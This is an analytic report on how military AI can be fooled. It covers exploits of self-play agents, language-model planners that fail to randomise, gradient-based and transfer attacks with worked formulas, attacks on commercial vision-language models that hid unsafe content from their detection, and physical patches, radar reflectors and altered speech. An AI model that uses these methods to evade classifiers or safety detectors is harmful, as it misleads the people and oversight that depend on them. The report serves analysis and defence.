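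The defences did help. The separately trained ring attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little compute. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them. But the next attack could still succeed, and some attacks took little compute to train. The gift attack took 6% of its victim's training compute, and the separately trained ring attack took less than 5%.

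Go should be a favourable case for a defender, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. I put less weight on that inference than on their experiments, because every program they attacked had learned by much the same kind of self-play.

Results from other games are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. Opponents trained to exploit an early version earned about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2, but only about 0.25 against later versions. More training made Solly harder to exploit, at least for that kind of attacker. In a two-player test in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, trained exploiters succeeded 94% of the time against an agent that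 had trained against a league of opponents.

### Military simulations

Much less evidence exists on military agents, partly because the agents have been weak. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning had yet to surpass human or scripted players in combat simulations for wargaming, and that it often failed in larger scenarios because the number of possible states grows exponentially. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* still described poor scaling in December 2025.

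Trained agents have done better in air combat, which involves fewer units. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent built for a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. One of its component policies averaged 28 wins against aggressive opponents and 22 against defensive ones, while another did slightly better against defensive opponents. A pilot who knew which policy was controlling the aircraft could choose the style it handled less well.

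Later designers have tried to vary the opposition. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft train first against simple opponents, then themselves, then a league of mixed behaviours. The program that commands them trains against a fixed mix of three behaviours, in shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. This mix is broader than a single script, but a real enemy could use other shares or a fourth behaviour.

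A cyber-defence simulation comes closest to the two-road example. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested several automated defenders against attackers that chose each path through a network about equally often. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning then lowered every defender's score significantly. It favoured a path through software vulnerabilities, which was quicker and gave defenders fewer steps to observe. According to the paper, this preference may explain the drop.

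Researchers are still building tests for course-of-action generators. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) presents COA-Bench, a small benchmark that sets Blue's plans against Red's through self-play. Its quality scores are synthetic, so they are weak evidence of how a plan would fare in battle. The developers also found that the scenario's framing had no effect on the content of the plans, and they fixed this flaw in the benchmark. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates operational plans and checks them in an adversarial simulation. This is better than checking them against fixed rules, but it tests a plan only against the particular Red being simulated.

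### Language models as planners

Planning software increasingly includes language models, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites work in which they draft courses of action quickly. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tried a language model as a wargame agent and judged its strategic reasoning to be at an early stage. Newer models reason better, but this does not necessarily make them harder to predict.

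Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a game much like the choice between two roads. One player wins if their choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one option to as much as eight times the base prize. That player should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent can profit from any other mix. With reasoning on, all six models chose the high-prize option in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

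The models sometimes failed even when they had the theory right. In all 28 replies that Foster sampled from two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the correct mix of actions but then justified picking only one. Foster also removed the opponent and told the models what probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, the same two models chose the likelier option in all 3,840 replies from each. If Blue told such a model to defend north two times in three, it would defend north every time.

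Access to a random number generator largely fixed this second problem, cutting the average error against the stated probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But some models often did not use the generator in the game itself. An informed opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% over the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against the other two. Blue would do better to have its staff set the probabilities and let ordinary software make the draw.

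People make the same mistake, and 96% of subjects in the human experiment that Foster adapted chose the high-prize option. But a force that gives every headquarters the same model also gives them the same habit, so what Red learns from fighting one brigade may help it against the next.

Red may also be able to choose conditions under which the planner plays worse. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three that had a deadline. Six games are far too few to establish a stable weakness, and Foster has since tested newer models from the same companies. But if a planner did play worse under a deadline, Red could impose one by issuing an ultimatum.

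Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) come closer to Gleave's method in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents in games that pit self-interest against cooperation. These agents could exploit a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, because it cooperated too readily at its low reasoning setting. A different training method, which takes the opponent's interests into account, produced a fixed agent that a new learner failed to exploit. These games reward cooperation, so the results are more relevant to ceasefire talks than to choosing a road to attack.

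### What a wartime opponent would have to learn

Gleave's and Wang's attackers could play the same frozen victim as often as they liked, and losing a game used only computing time. Red cannot fight a million battles against Blue's planner. In a real battle, weather, broken radios and officers who overrule the software would also often make it hard for Red to tell what the planner had recommended.

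Red could instead practise in a simulator against a stolen copy of Blue's planner, a proxy model or the public model from which Blue built it. Wang's team suggests that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open-source system and use it against a closed one, and their Go expert's wins show that a person can make this transfer. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that an attacker may need even less for a different kind of attack, which tampers with what a team of agents observes. Some of its attacks worked without the data needed to train a proxy, and in two StarCraft settings one came close to the white-box result. In war, Red would first need a way to alter those observations.

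A simple habit is much easier to find than the ring attack. If Blue chose which road to defend by tossing a coin, it would defend the north five times in a row only about 3% of the time. A Red that met a northern defence in five straight raids would therefore have good reason to try the south. Border patrols, air-defence alerts and drone raids happen often enough for an opponent to spot such habits, but a major offensive may happen only once.

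Blue can also change its planner between encounters, which the victims in these experiments could not do. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. A military planner handled this way would stay unchanged long enough for Red to study it.

Red also takes a risk, because a strategy built around one opponent's blind spot can fail badly against anyone else. Wang's adversary beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. Similarly, Red might mass its forces on the southern road because Blue's software never defends it, then meet a prepared defence there because a Blue officer ignored the software.

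## How adversarial examples are made, and how much an attacker must know

The attacks on planning agents used only moves that the contest allowed. Against a classifier, Red can alter the input, and if it has a copy of the model, it can calculate which alteration will do the most damage. Engineers train a model on fixed images by adjusting its parameters θ to lower the loss L, the penalty for wrong answers. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image x to raise the loss.

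### The fast gradient sign method

To do this, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, lists one slope per pixel. If the slope is positive, brightening that pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does. Finding the gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training to find the slope for every parameter, also gives the slope for every pixel.

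Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and x' the adversarial example. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the gradient, then brightens every pixel with a positive slope and darkens every pixel with a negative slope, each by ε. This raises the loss as much as the limit on each pixel allows, at least where the loss is roughly linear.

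One network misclassified 87% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, when ε was 0.1. It assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so trusting only high-confidence labels would have given an analyst little protection.

### A worked example

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose Blue's model takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "launcher" and a negative one means "no launcher". The weights have an average size of 0.01, and one picture of a launcher scores +1.2.

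Red sets ε at 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. It darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Every pixel then lowers the score by 0.02 times the size of its weight:

total shift = ε × average weight size × number of inputs = 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2

The score falls from +1.2 to −0.8, and the launcher disappears from Blue's screen. With only 100 inputs and the same average weight, the score would have shifted by 0.02 and the label would have stayed the same. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, because many tiny changes add up.

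Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because about half the pixels raise the score and half lower it. If all 10,000 weights had a size of exactly 0.01, random changes of 0.02 would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change Red achieved. A detector can therefore pass every test with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker. Training on noisy images did not help much. Networks that Goodfellow's team trained this way on handwritten digits misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% for a network trained normally.

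### Taking several small steps

A real network is not linear, so the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the original image. A large step may overshoot. The iterated form of FGSM therefore divides the step into T smaller ones and computes a new gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x_t), y)) ), with α = ε/T

The clip function pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this version to Kurakin and colleagues, who published it in 2016 along with a targeted version designed to produce a particular wrong answer. To make a milk lorry look like a launcher, for example, Red would lower the loss for the label "launcher" instead of raising the loss for "lorry".

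The extra steps make a large difference when the attacker has the model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested both forms of attack on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing no pixel by more than 16 points on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A single step fooled the model on 49.2% of images, while ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

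### Attacking a model without having it

The formulas require the model's parameters. If Red doesn't have the parameters, it can try to estimate the gradient by querying the model. In a score-based attack, Red changes a pixel slightly, submits the image, and measures how much the output score changes. Doing this one pixel at a time for a 10,000-pixel picture would take 10,001 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many pixels at once. In a decision-based attack, Red sees only the final label. It can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the picture it wants to use, keeping each change that leaves the label wrong.

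Both methods need the model's outputs, which Red can rarely get from a deployed military system. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, a paper on overhead pictures of vehicles, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) likewise observe that feedback from an image classifier is much harder to get without direct access.

With a proxy model, Red does not need answers from Blue's model. Red collects pictures of its own vehicles, labels them, and trains a classifier that does roughly the same job as Blue's. It uses gradients computed on this proxy to make an adversarial example, then relies on transfer to fool Blue's model. Red can first test the example on other models it has trained or downloaded, but it cannot check whether the attack works on Blue's model before using it.

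### Why attacks transfer

In the linear example, suppose Red has a proxy model instead of Blue's weights. Every weight in both models has a size of 0.01, but some differ in sign between the two. Red's change lowers Blue's score at pixels where the signs match and raises it at the rest. If a is the share of pixels where the signs match, the total shift is 2a − 1 times what it would be with Blue's own weights.

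| Pixels on which the models agree | Blue's score at ε = 0.02 | Blue's score at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Red has Blue's weights) | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 85% | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50% (no better than chance) | +1.2 | +1.2 |

A negative score means that the attack worked. Red can make up for a poorer proxy of Blue's model by changing the picture more, although a person or a filter is then more likely to notice. If the proxy agrees with Blue's model no more often than chance, changing the picture more does not help.

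Goodfellow and colleagues argue, in essence, that adversarial examples transfer between models because they lie in broad regions rather than in tiny pockets that one model happens to get wrong. In their account, any large enough change roughly along the gradient reaches such a region, and different models have similar gradients because training on the same task gives them similar weights. To test this, they made adversarial examples on one network and gave them to a simple, nearly linear classifier. When both models were wrong, their wrong labels matched 84.6% of the time. For a third model, designed to behave much less linearly, the figure was 54.3%. They accept that their explanation does not cover every shared mistake.

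*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later measured how networks behave along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found more bends there than in random directions. This contradicts the earlier claim that networks are close to linear around an image. It weakens the explanation for transfer less, because that explanation depends mainly on the two models' gradients pointing in similar directions.

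Another well-known account attributes transfer to the data. Images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and a model learns them in training because they lower the loss. Two models trained on similar images will learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that alters those patterns fools both. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that transfer should weaken as Red's data and model become less like Blue's, but neither includes an estimate of how much.

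### RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured this for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a car, a dog or a ship. Blue's model was a small convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters. It classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Published models do much better on CIFAR-10, but the team had to train many networks, so it chose one that trained quickly.

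Red attacked with FGSM and could change every pixel. It made 10,000 adversarial images from pictures Blue's model had never seen. The team tested five levels of knowledge, and Red had to train a proxy in all but the first. When Red did not know something about Blue's model, the team assumed Red guessed wrong. Red never knew the random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training, so even a proxy with the same design and data differed from Blue's model.

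| What Red knows | Fall in Blue's accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

With ten equally common classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Even when Red knew nothing about Blue's data or architecture, its attack brought the accuracy of Blue's model most of the way down to that level. Complete secrecy reduced the 65-point loss in accuracy by only 10 points, so the attack kept about 85% of its effect.

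The team then made Red's task harder by heavily blurring the pictures Red used to train its proxy, to simulate an opponent that records images at a different resolution or with a different sensor. The blurring raised Blue's accuracy under attack from 18% to 20%.

An attack is therefore weaker, but can still work, when Red and Blue use different algorithms and data. Differences between the two sides make Red's behaviour harder for Blue's models to predict, but give Blue little protection when Red attacks those models.

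The experiment is less informative about which secrets matter most. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Blue prioritize protecting its parameters and training data. In their results, however, knowing the parameters gained Red 2 points when it already had the data and architecture, and the data alone helped slightly less than the architecture alone. A gap of one point could easily come from chance variation between training runs. The team says that revealing such details gave Red only a minor advantage, but expects this to vary from case to case.

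RAND concludes overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require too much knowledge and are impractical to carry out. For images, this experiment gives little support to the point about knowledge. RAND's outdoor trials, in which Red could not edit pixels, provide stronger evidence for the conclusion.

### How far the result extends

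CIFAR-10 is a toy problem whose images are much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain why Red's attack did so well without inside knowledge, since Red could train a proxy very similar to Blue's model. An army photographing its own launchers on its own roads would probably collect data less like Blue's than a blurred version of the same collection would be.

Red's guess about the architecture was also only mildly wrong, since Red appears to have chosen the right family of network and missed only its size. The report gives Blue's network 64 hidden layers and Red's 32, although a note describes the network as having three layers, so the numbers may refer to the width of the layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues included a larger mismatch in their benchmark. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and on ViT, a vision transformer.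 The table shows how often each model misclassified the altered images.

| Attack designed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS, a recent method | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

With the basic attacks, using a different family of network from the proxy's protected the victim far better than RAND's result suggests. Taking several steps instead of one made the attacks transfer less well, because the extra steps exploited quirks that only the proxy had. Adding momentum, which makes each step partly continue in the direction of earlier ones, raised both transfer rates slightly above those of the single-step attack.

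OPS, in the last row, removes most of that protection. It computes its gradients under many random transformations, so the resulting change depends less on the details of one proxy. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 13 test models, including ResNet-50 itself and five with defences. RAND tested only plain FGSM, so its experiment probably understates what a modern attacker could do with the same proxy.

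Red can also train several proxies and attack them together. When Wang's team designed the momentum attack on four convolutional networks at once, its success rate against ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. This requires more computing but no more knowledge of Blue. In the benchmark, several newer methods did worse than older ones that the newer methods' inventors had left out of their comparisons, so a paper's claim to have the strongest attack needs independent checking.

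All these rates count any wrong answer as a success, so they overstate how useful the attacks would be to Red. If Blue's software calls a launcher a tank, Blue may still fire at it. Red needs a harmless label such as "milk lorry", and attacks that aim for a chosen label transfer much less well. OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of images when any wrong label counted, but on only 13.0% when it had to produce a particular one. Among the methods that, like OPS, compute gradients on transformed images, the highest targeted rate against ViT was 41.5%. The best method designed specifically for targeted attacks reached 23.0%.

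### Radar and infrared

The military question is often whether a proxy trained on one kind of data can defeat a model trained on another. Red is unlikely to have Blue's radar images, but it can simulate radar images of its own vehicles. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studied this for automatic target recognition in synthetic aperture radar. The attacker trained its proxy only on simulated images, while the victim model was trained on real measurements. The paper describes the resulting transfer as "non-negligible", so the attack can work, but this doesn't show that it is reliable. Even without any real data, Red can also try to adjust its proxy so that its gradients are closer to those of a model trained on such data.

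Kalin and colleagues trained the same network design separately on colour, greyscale and infrared overhead images of vehicles, and on the red, green and blue channels alone. They then built attacks on one channel and tried them on the others. The infrared model resisted FGSM and a close variant when the attack was built on another channel, but the other four types of attack still worked on most channels. Infrared would look like a good defence in a test that used only FGSM, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on results from that attack.

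### Vision-language models

Armed forces now also use models that describe images in words and answer questions about them. Only the companies that build the leading commercial models have the parameters, and they replace the models often. An attacker might therefore expect a proxy to go out of date quickly.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested this on 24 vision-language models. They designed their changes to the images using three versions of CLIP, a freely available model that matches pictures with captions, without querying the target models. Each altered image was meant to make the target describe a different picture, chosen in advance, such as a market scene. No pixel could change by more than 16 brightness steps out of 255.

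The attack succeeded an average of 77.1% of the time across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two methods published in 2025 averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three proxies. Two others from that year, which used different proxies, averaged less than 3%. The gain over the methods with the same proxies suggests that a low transfer rate can result as much from the attacker's technique as from the target's resistance. Blue therefore cannot assume that a model will resist new transfer attacks because it resisted those of the previous year.

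The attack worked less often when the change to the image was smaller. On six of the commercial models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% with 16 brightness steps to 67.3% with 12 and 47.7% with 8. Longer reasoning was not a dependable defence, and it may only make the mistake more convincing if the model reasons from a false description. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high level of it.

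These figures cannot be compared directly with the targeted results for ViT. Nie and colleagues had a language model score how closely the target model's description of the altered image matched its description of the chosen picture, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. A description can pass that test while getting details wrong. The people who developed the winning method also ran the comparison with earlier methods, and nobody else appears to have repeated it yet.

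In one test that is closer to a detector's job, they asked models whether an image contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence, and counted how often the attack hid it. The detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attack produced these false negatives using proxies that anyone can download.

The attacker in these experiments controlled every pixel of a digital file. Red has that control over a photograph it posts online for Blue's analysts to collect, although websites often compress and resize pictures, which may weaken the attack. Red would have to break into Blue's network to alter video from Blue's own drone. Otherwise it has to put the pattern on the launcher itself, where distance, angle and light may make it less effective.

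## Fooling sensors in the field with patterns, reflectors, altered speech and decoys

An attacker who paints a launcher controls only the paint, while the pixels in Blue's picture also depend on the sun, the haze, the camera and the drone's route. Red has a reason to accept these limits because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an intruder with enough access to edit Blue's pixels could do more destructive things than disturb a few images. In their trials of cameras and radar, they therefore considered only changes that Red could make to physical objects.

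### Making a pattern that survives the camera

Suppose Red paints a launcher 10 metres long with black and white stripes 5 centimetres wide. At a range of 50 metres, each pixel of Blue's camera covers 1 centimetre, so every stripe is five pixels wide. At 500 metres, each pixel covers 10 centimetres and blends a black stripe with a white one, so the pattern looks grey. The launcher itself is still 100 pixels long, enough for a detector to find. Red could make the stripes ten times as wide, and they would stay visible at up to ten times the range. But the launcher would have room for only a tenth as many, and digital attacks get much of their strength from adding up many small changes.

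Viewing angle, light and printing also limit how well a pattern works. A pattern on the roof does nothing against a camera that sees only the side, and it looks squashed when seen at an angle. Evening sun changes its colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show.

The usual remedy is to optimise the pattern over many such conditions at once. Athalye and colleagues set out this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) and used it to print a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. In symbols, Red looks for the pattern δ that makes this average as large as possible:

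(1/m) · Σ L( f_θ( t_j(x, δ) ), y )

Here t_j puts the pattern on the launcher in picture x and applies the j-th of m random conditions, such as "half the size, turned 30 degrees, in dim light". Red's computer draws a batch of conditions and averages the gradient of the loss over them. It then changes the pattern slightly in the direction that raises the average loss, replaces any colour the printer cannot produce, and repeats with new conditions.

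The result is a compromise. One pattern might hide the launcher in 95% of close pictures but only 5% of distant ones, while a more robust pattern hides it in 60% of both. If half of Blue's pictures are distant, the robust pattern is better on average (60% against 50%), but it is worse whenever Blue's drone flies low and takes close pictures. The method also prepares the pattern only for conditions that Red thought to include.

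### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors. They drove a Jeep Wrangler, which stood in for a high-value Red vehicle, around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The team fixed patches to the Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route, and ran three object detectors on the footage. The detectors had the same design but were trained on different sets of overhead images.

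The team designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, the best case for Red. When they pasted the patches digitally into pictures from the detectors' training collections, detection fell to nearly zero on all three. The printed patches were much less effective. They disrupted the detectors when the drone was low but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the pattern was no longer distinct in the camera's images. In the team's published examples from 100 feet, the detectors put two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The boxes located the Jeep incorrectly but would still have drawn an analyst's attention to it.

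The trial is hard to interpret. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, two had been trained on satellite images of towns and cities, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The team made one patch robust to changes in scale, and a Red force with more time might get a pattern to work above 100 feet.

Zhang and colleagues infer that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, which would restrict the method to targets that rarely move. They compare the trial, with a viewing distance of about 0.4 kilometres, to an aircraft at 25,000 feet looking from 250 kilometres away. But the pattern disappears when too few pixels cover it, and that depends on the lens as well as the distance. A surveillance aircraft has a much longer lens than the drone in the trial. If it zooms in until the launcher covers as many pixels as the Jeep did at low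 altitude, the pattern is just as distinct. Patches are therefore probably least useful against wide-area search, in which each vehicle covers few pixels. Blue also needs software most for that task, because a person can watch a single vehicle that a drone is already following.

### Norwegian frigates and Dutch video

A ship offers more room for a pattern than a Jeep. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment trained neural networks to design patterns that would make a classifier mistake frigates for civilian ships. They inserted the patterns into photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts instead of painting real ships, and used blurred edges and slight transparency to imitate paint.

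One pattern, designed to fool a classifier trained only on pictures of frigates and cruise ships, succeeded on five of six test photographs. It fooled a deeper network trained on the same pictures only once, and it had no effect on three classifiers trained on a much larger collection of military and civilian ships. Checkerboards and pieces of cruise ships put in the same place fooled none of the classifiers, so the effect depended on the particular pattern.

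The team then designed a pattern against four classifiers at once to make them less confident. Each classifier labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. The team tested the pattern only on the classifiers it had used to design it, so the result doesn't show that the pattern would transfer to others. Six photographs are also too few to give a reliable success rate. In earlier work, the same group found that its patterns withstood noise better than a loss of contrast or resolution, which fits what happened to the patches on the Jeep.

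Distance mattered much less in a 2024 Dutch experiment by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, described in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used existing video of nine land vehicles, from a T-72 tank to a pickup truck, driving in circles 1 to 4.5 kilometres from the cameras. They trained a detector on the video and computed one faint overlay to add to every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps.

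They measured the damage by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and raises few false alarms. The team computed the overlay from vehicles at 1,500 metres, but on daytime infrared video it also cut the average score at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left the score at 0.55.

The overlay worked at all these distances because it covered the whole image, like dirt on a lens, rather than just the vehicles, so it did not shrink as they got further away. Red would need access to the camera or its video stream to add it, whereas Zhang's team assumed that Red had no such access. The Dutch experiment is therefore evidence of what an intruder could do, but it leaves open whether paint on a vehicle would work at 1,500 metres.

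Changing the camera weakened the attack far more. An overlay computed for daytime infrared video cut the score by up to 97% on that kind of video, but by only 39% on infrared video shot at night and 29% on ordinary daylight video. An overlay computed for ordinary video cut the infrared scores by 7% in daytime and 2% at night. An attacker who did not know which camera Blue would use could lose most of the effect.

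### How long a pattern hides a vehicle

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very good patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If the patch fools the detector in 99% of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames per second. They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately.

The calculation assumes that the patch's success in one frame is independent of its success in the next. This is doubtful because consecutive frames are almost identical. Van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only every 15th frame for this reason. The table compares three possibilities. In each, the patch fails in 1% of frames overall.

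| How long each success or failure lasts | Average time until a detection | Chance of staying hidden for 10 seconds | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% | Almost zero |
| Half a second | 50 seconds | 82% | 30% |
| The whole flight | No detection in 99 flights out of 100 | 99% | 99% |

The same 99% success rate can therefore mean that the vehicle is hidden for a few seconds or for an entire flight. A real patch would probably fall in between, working while the drone sees the vehicle from one side and failing when the viewing angle changes.

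Longer failures also help Blue, because 15 detections in a row are more convincing than one. If failures were independent, as the team assumes, a tracker that required two consecutive detections would wait more than five minutes on average. A tracker that accepted single detections would find the vehicle sooner but would also accept isolated false alarms. Researchers would need to measure how failures cluster in real video to settle the matter, but RAND's printed patches never worked well enough for that.

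### Corner reflectors against radar

Ordinary paint has little effect on radar. A corner reflector, which is cheaper than radar-absorbing paint, has three metal surfaces at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source, so it appears as a bright spot in a radar image. RAND estimates that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure nearby objects. Reflectors are easy to carry, and several facing different ways cover most angles.

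Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of reflectors on a detector for synthetic aperture radar. They trained the detector on images of ten kinds of military vehicle that another developer had inserted into larger radar scenes. They then calculated what a one-foot reflector would look like and added it digitally to the centre of each vehicle.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
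| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

Reflectors away from the vehicles had no measurable effect on the detector's score, so the drop in score came from obscuring the vehicles themselves. This result also suggests that a bare reflector would make a poor decoy against this detector, since many confident false alarms would have lowered the score.

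Retraining almost completely repaired the damage for the arrangement that the detector was retrained on, but the team did not report testing it on several reflectors, larger ones or reflectors away from the centre. The Go programs in the earlier experiments learned to resist one version of an attack and then lost to another, and the retrained detector could fail in the same way. The team expects that large enough reflectors could obscure a scene completely.

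Blue must also notice the problem before it can retrain. Red's reflectors make this easier, because bright spots usually come from something man-made and ordinary software can find them without AI. Blue might then send a camera to look.

Red could instead use a transmitter that records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. This requires Red to track the radar very accurately, but it can add noise or false objects anywhere in the image and deceive analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues see no operational reason to use such equipment to add noise that fools only AI.

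### Altered speech

Blue may also use AI to identify speakers in intercepted radio messages and transcribe what they say. Red wants to defeat this software while keeping the message clear to its own listener. Red could encrypt the message, but Zhang and colleagues excluded encryption so that they could compare ways of altering speech.

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that adds faint static to a recording, computed to make a transcription model write a phrase of the attacker's choice. They recorded the words "we plan on retreating" and got the software to transcribe them as "continue forward", although the altered recording sounded the same to a person. Computing the static took about a minute per second of audio.

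They then compared this attack with simple alterations, using a different model that identifies speakers. The test used clips from 100 speakers of Mandarin Chinese.

| Alteration | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed static (Carlini and Wagner) | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times per second the sound wave is measured. Reducing it by 10% significantly lowered the model's accuracy, and the team says a listener would not notice the change. Blue could respond by training the model on several sampling rates or converting every recording to the lowest one.

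These figures show that a crude change can do great damage if the model's developers did not prepare for it. They do not fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that sophisticated attacks on speech are less effective than simple ones. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool transcription models, but the test measured speaker identification. On transcription, the team confirmed that the attack could reach a 100% success rate.

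Simple alterations are also easier to detect. When the team plotted the statistical properties of the clips, those with ordinary static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups, while those with computed static were much harder to pick out.

Delivery was the main obstacle for the computed static. When the team played the altered clips into a microphone and sent them by radio, the added noise ruined the attack. In a test with one radio device, even unaltered speech arrived with too much noise for the software to transcribe. Other researchers have made more progress with FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition that needs only the model's answers to queries. Zhang and colleagues cite success rates of 70% to 100% when the sound travelled through the air, and 34% to 68% when the attack had to transfer to other models. But they note that researchers typically run such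 tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

### How far RAND's doubts extend

The Jeep trial is good evidence for RAND's scepticism about attacks that hide objects, because the patches failed at a modest height even though Red knew everything about the detectors. RAND adds that Red often has cheaper and more effective options than adversarial examples. A camouflage net, for instance, can hide a launcher from people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that researchers picked their best examples.

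The trials are weaker evidence about newer systems because the detectors used a design from 2015 and the patches a method from 2019. Recent transfer attacks on digital images work far better than earlier ones, as Nie and colleagues found with vision-language models, but success on a digital file doesn't show that a printed pattern will still work in the weather and on a distant camera. RAND's team warned that attacks keep developing and that its success rates apply only to the models and attacks it tested.

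RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by its European branch for the British Foreign Office, treats attacks on military AI as a possible threat to strategic stability. It examines how attacks that disrupt or manipulate AI systems, in critical infrastructure as well as armed forces, could affect escalation and trust between states. This does not contradict the 2022 conclusion, since a printed patch may be a poor way to cause such a disruption even if other attacks can.

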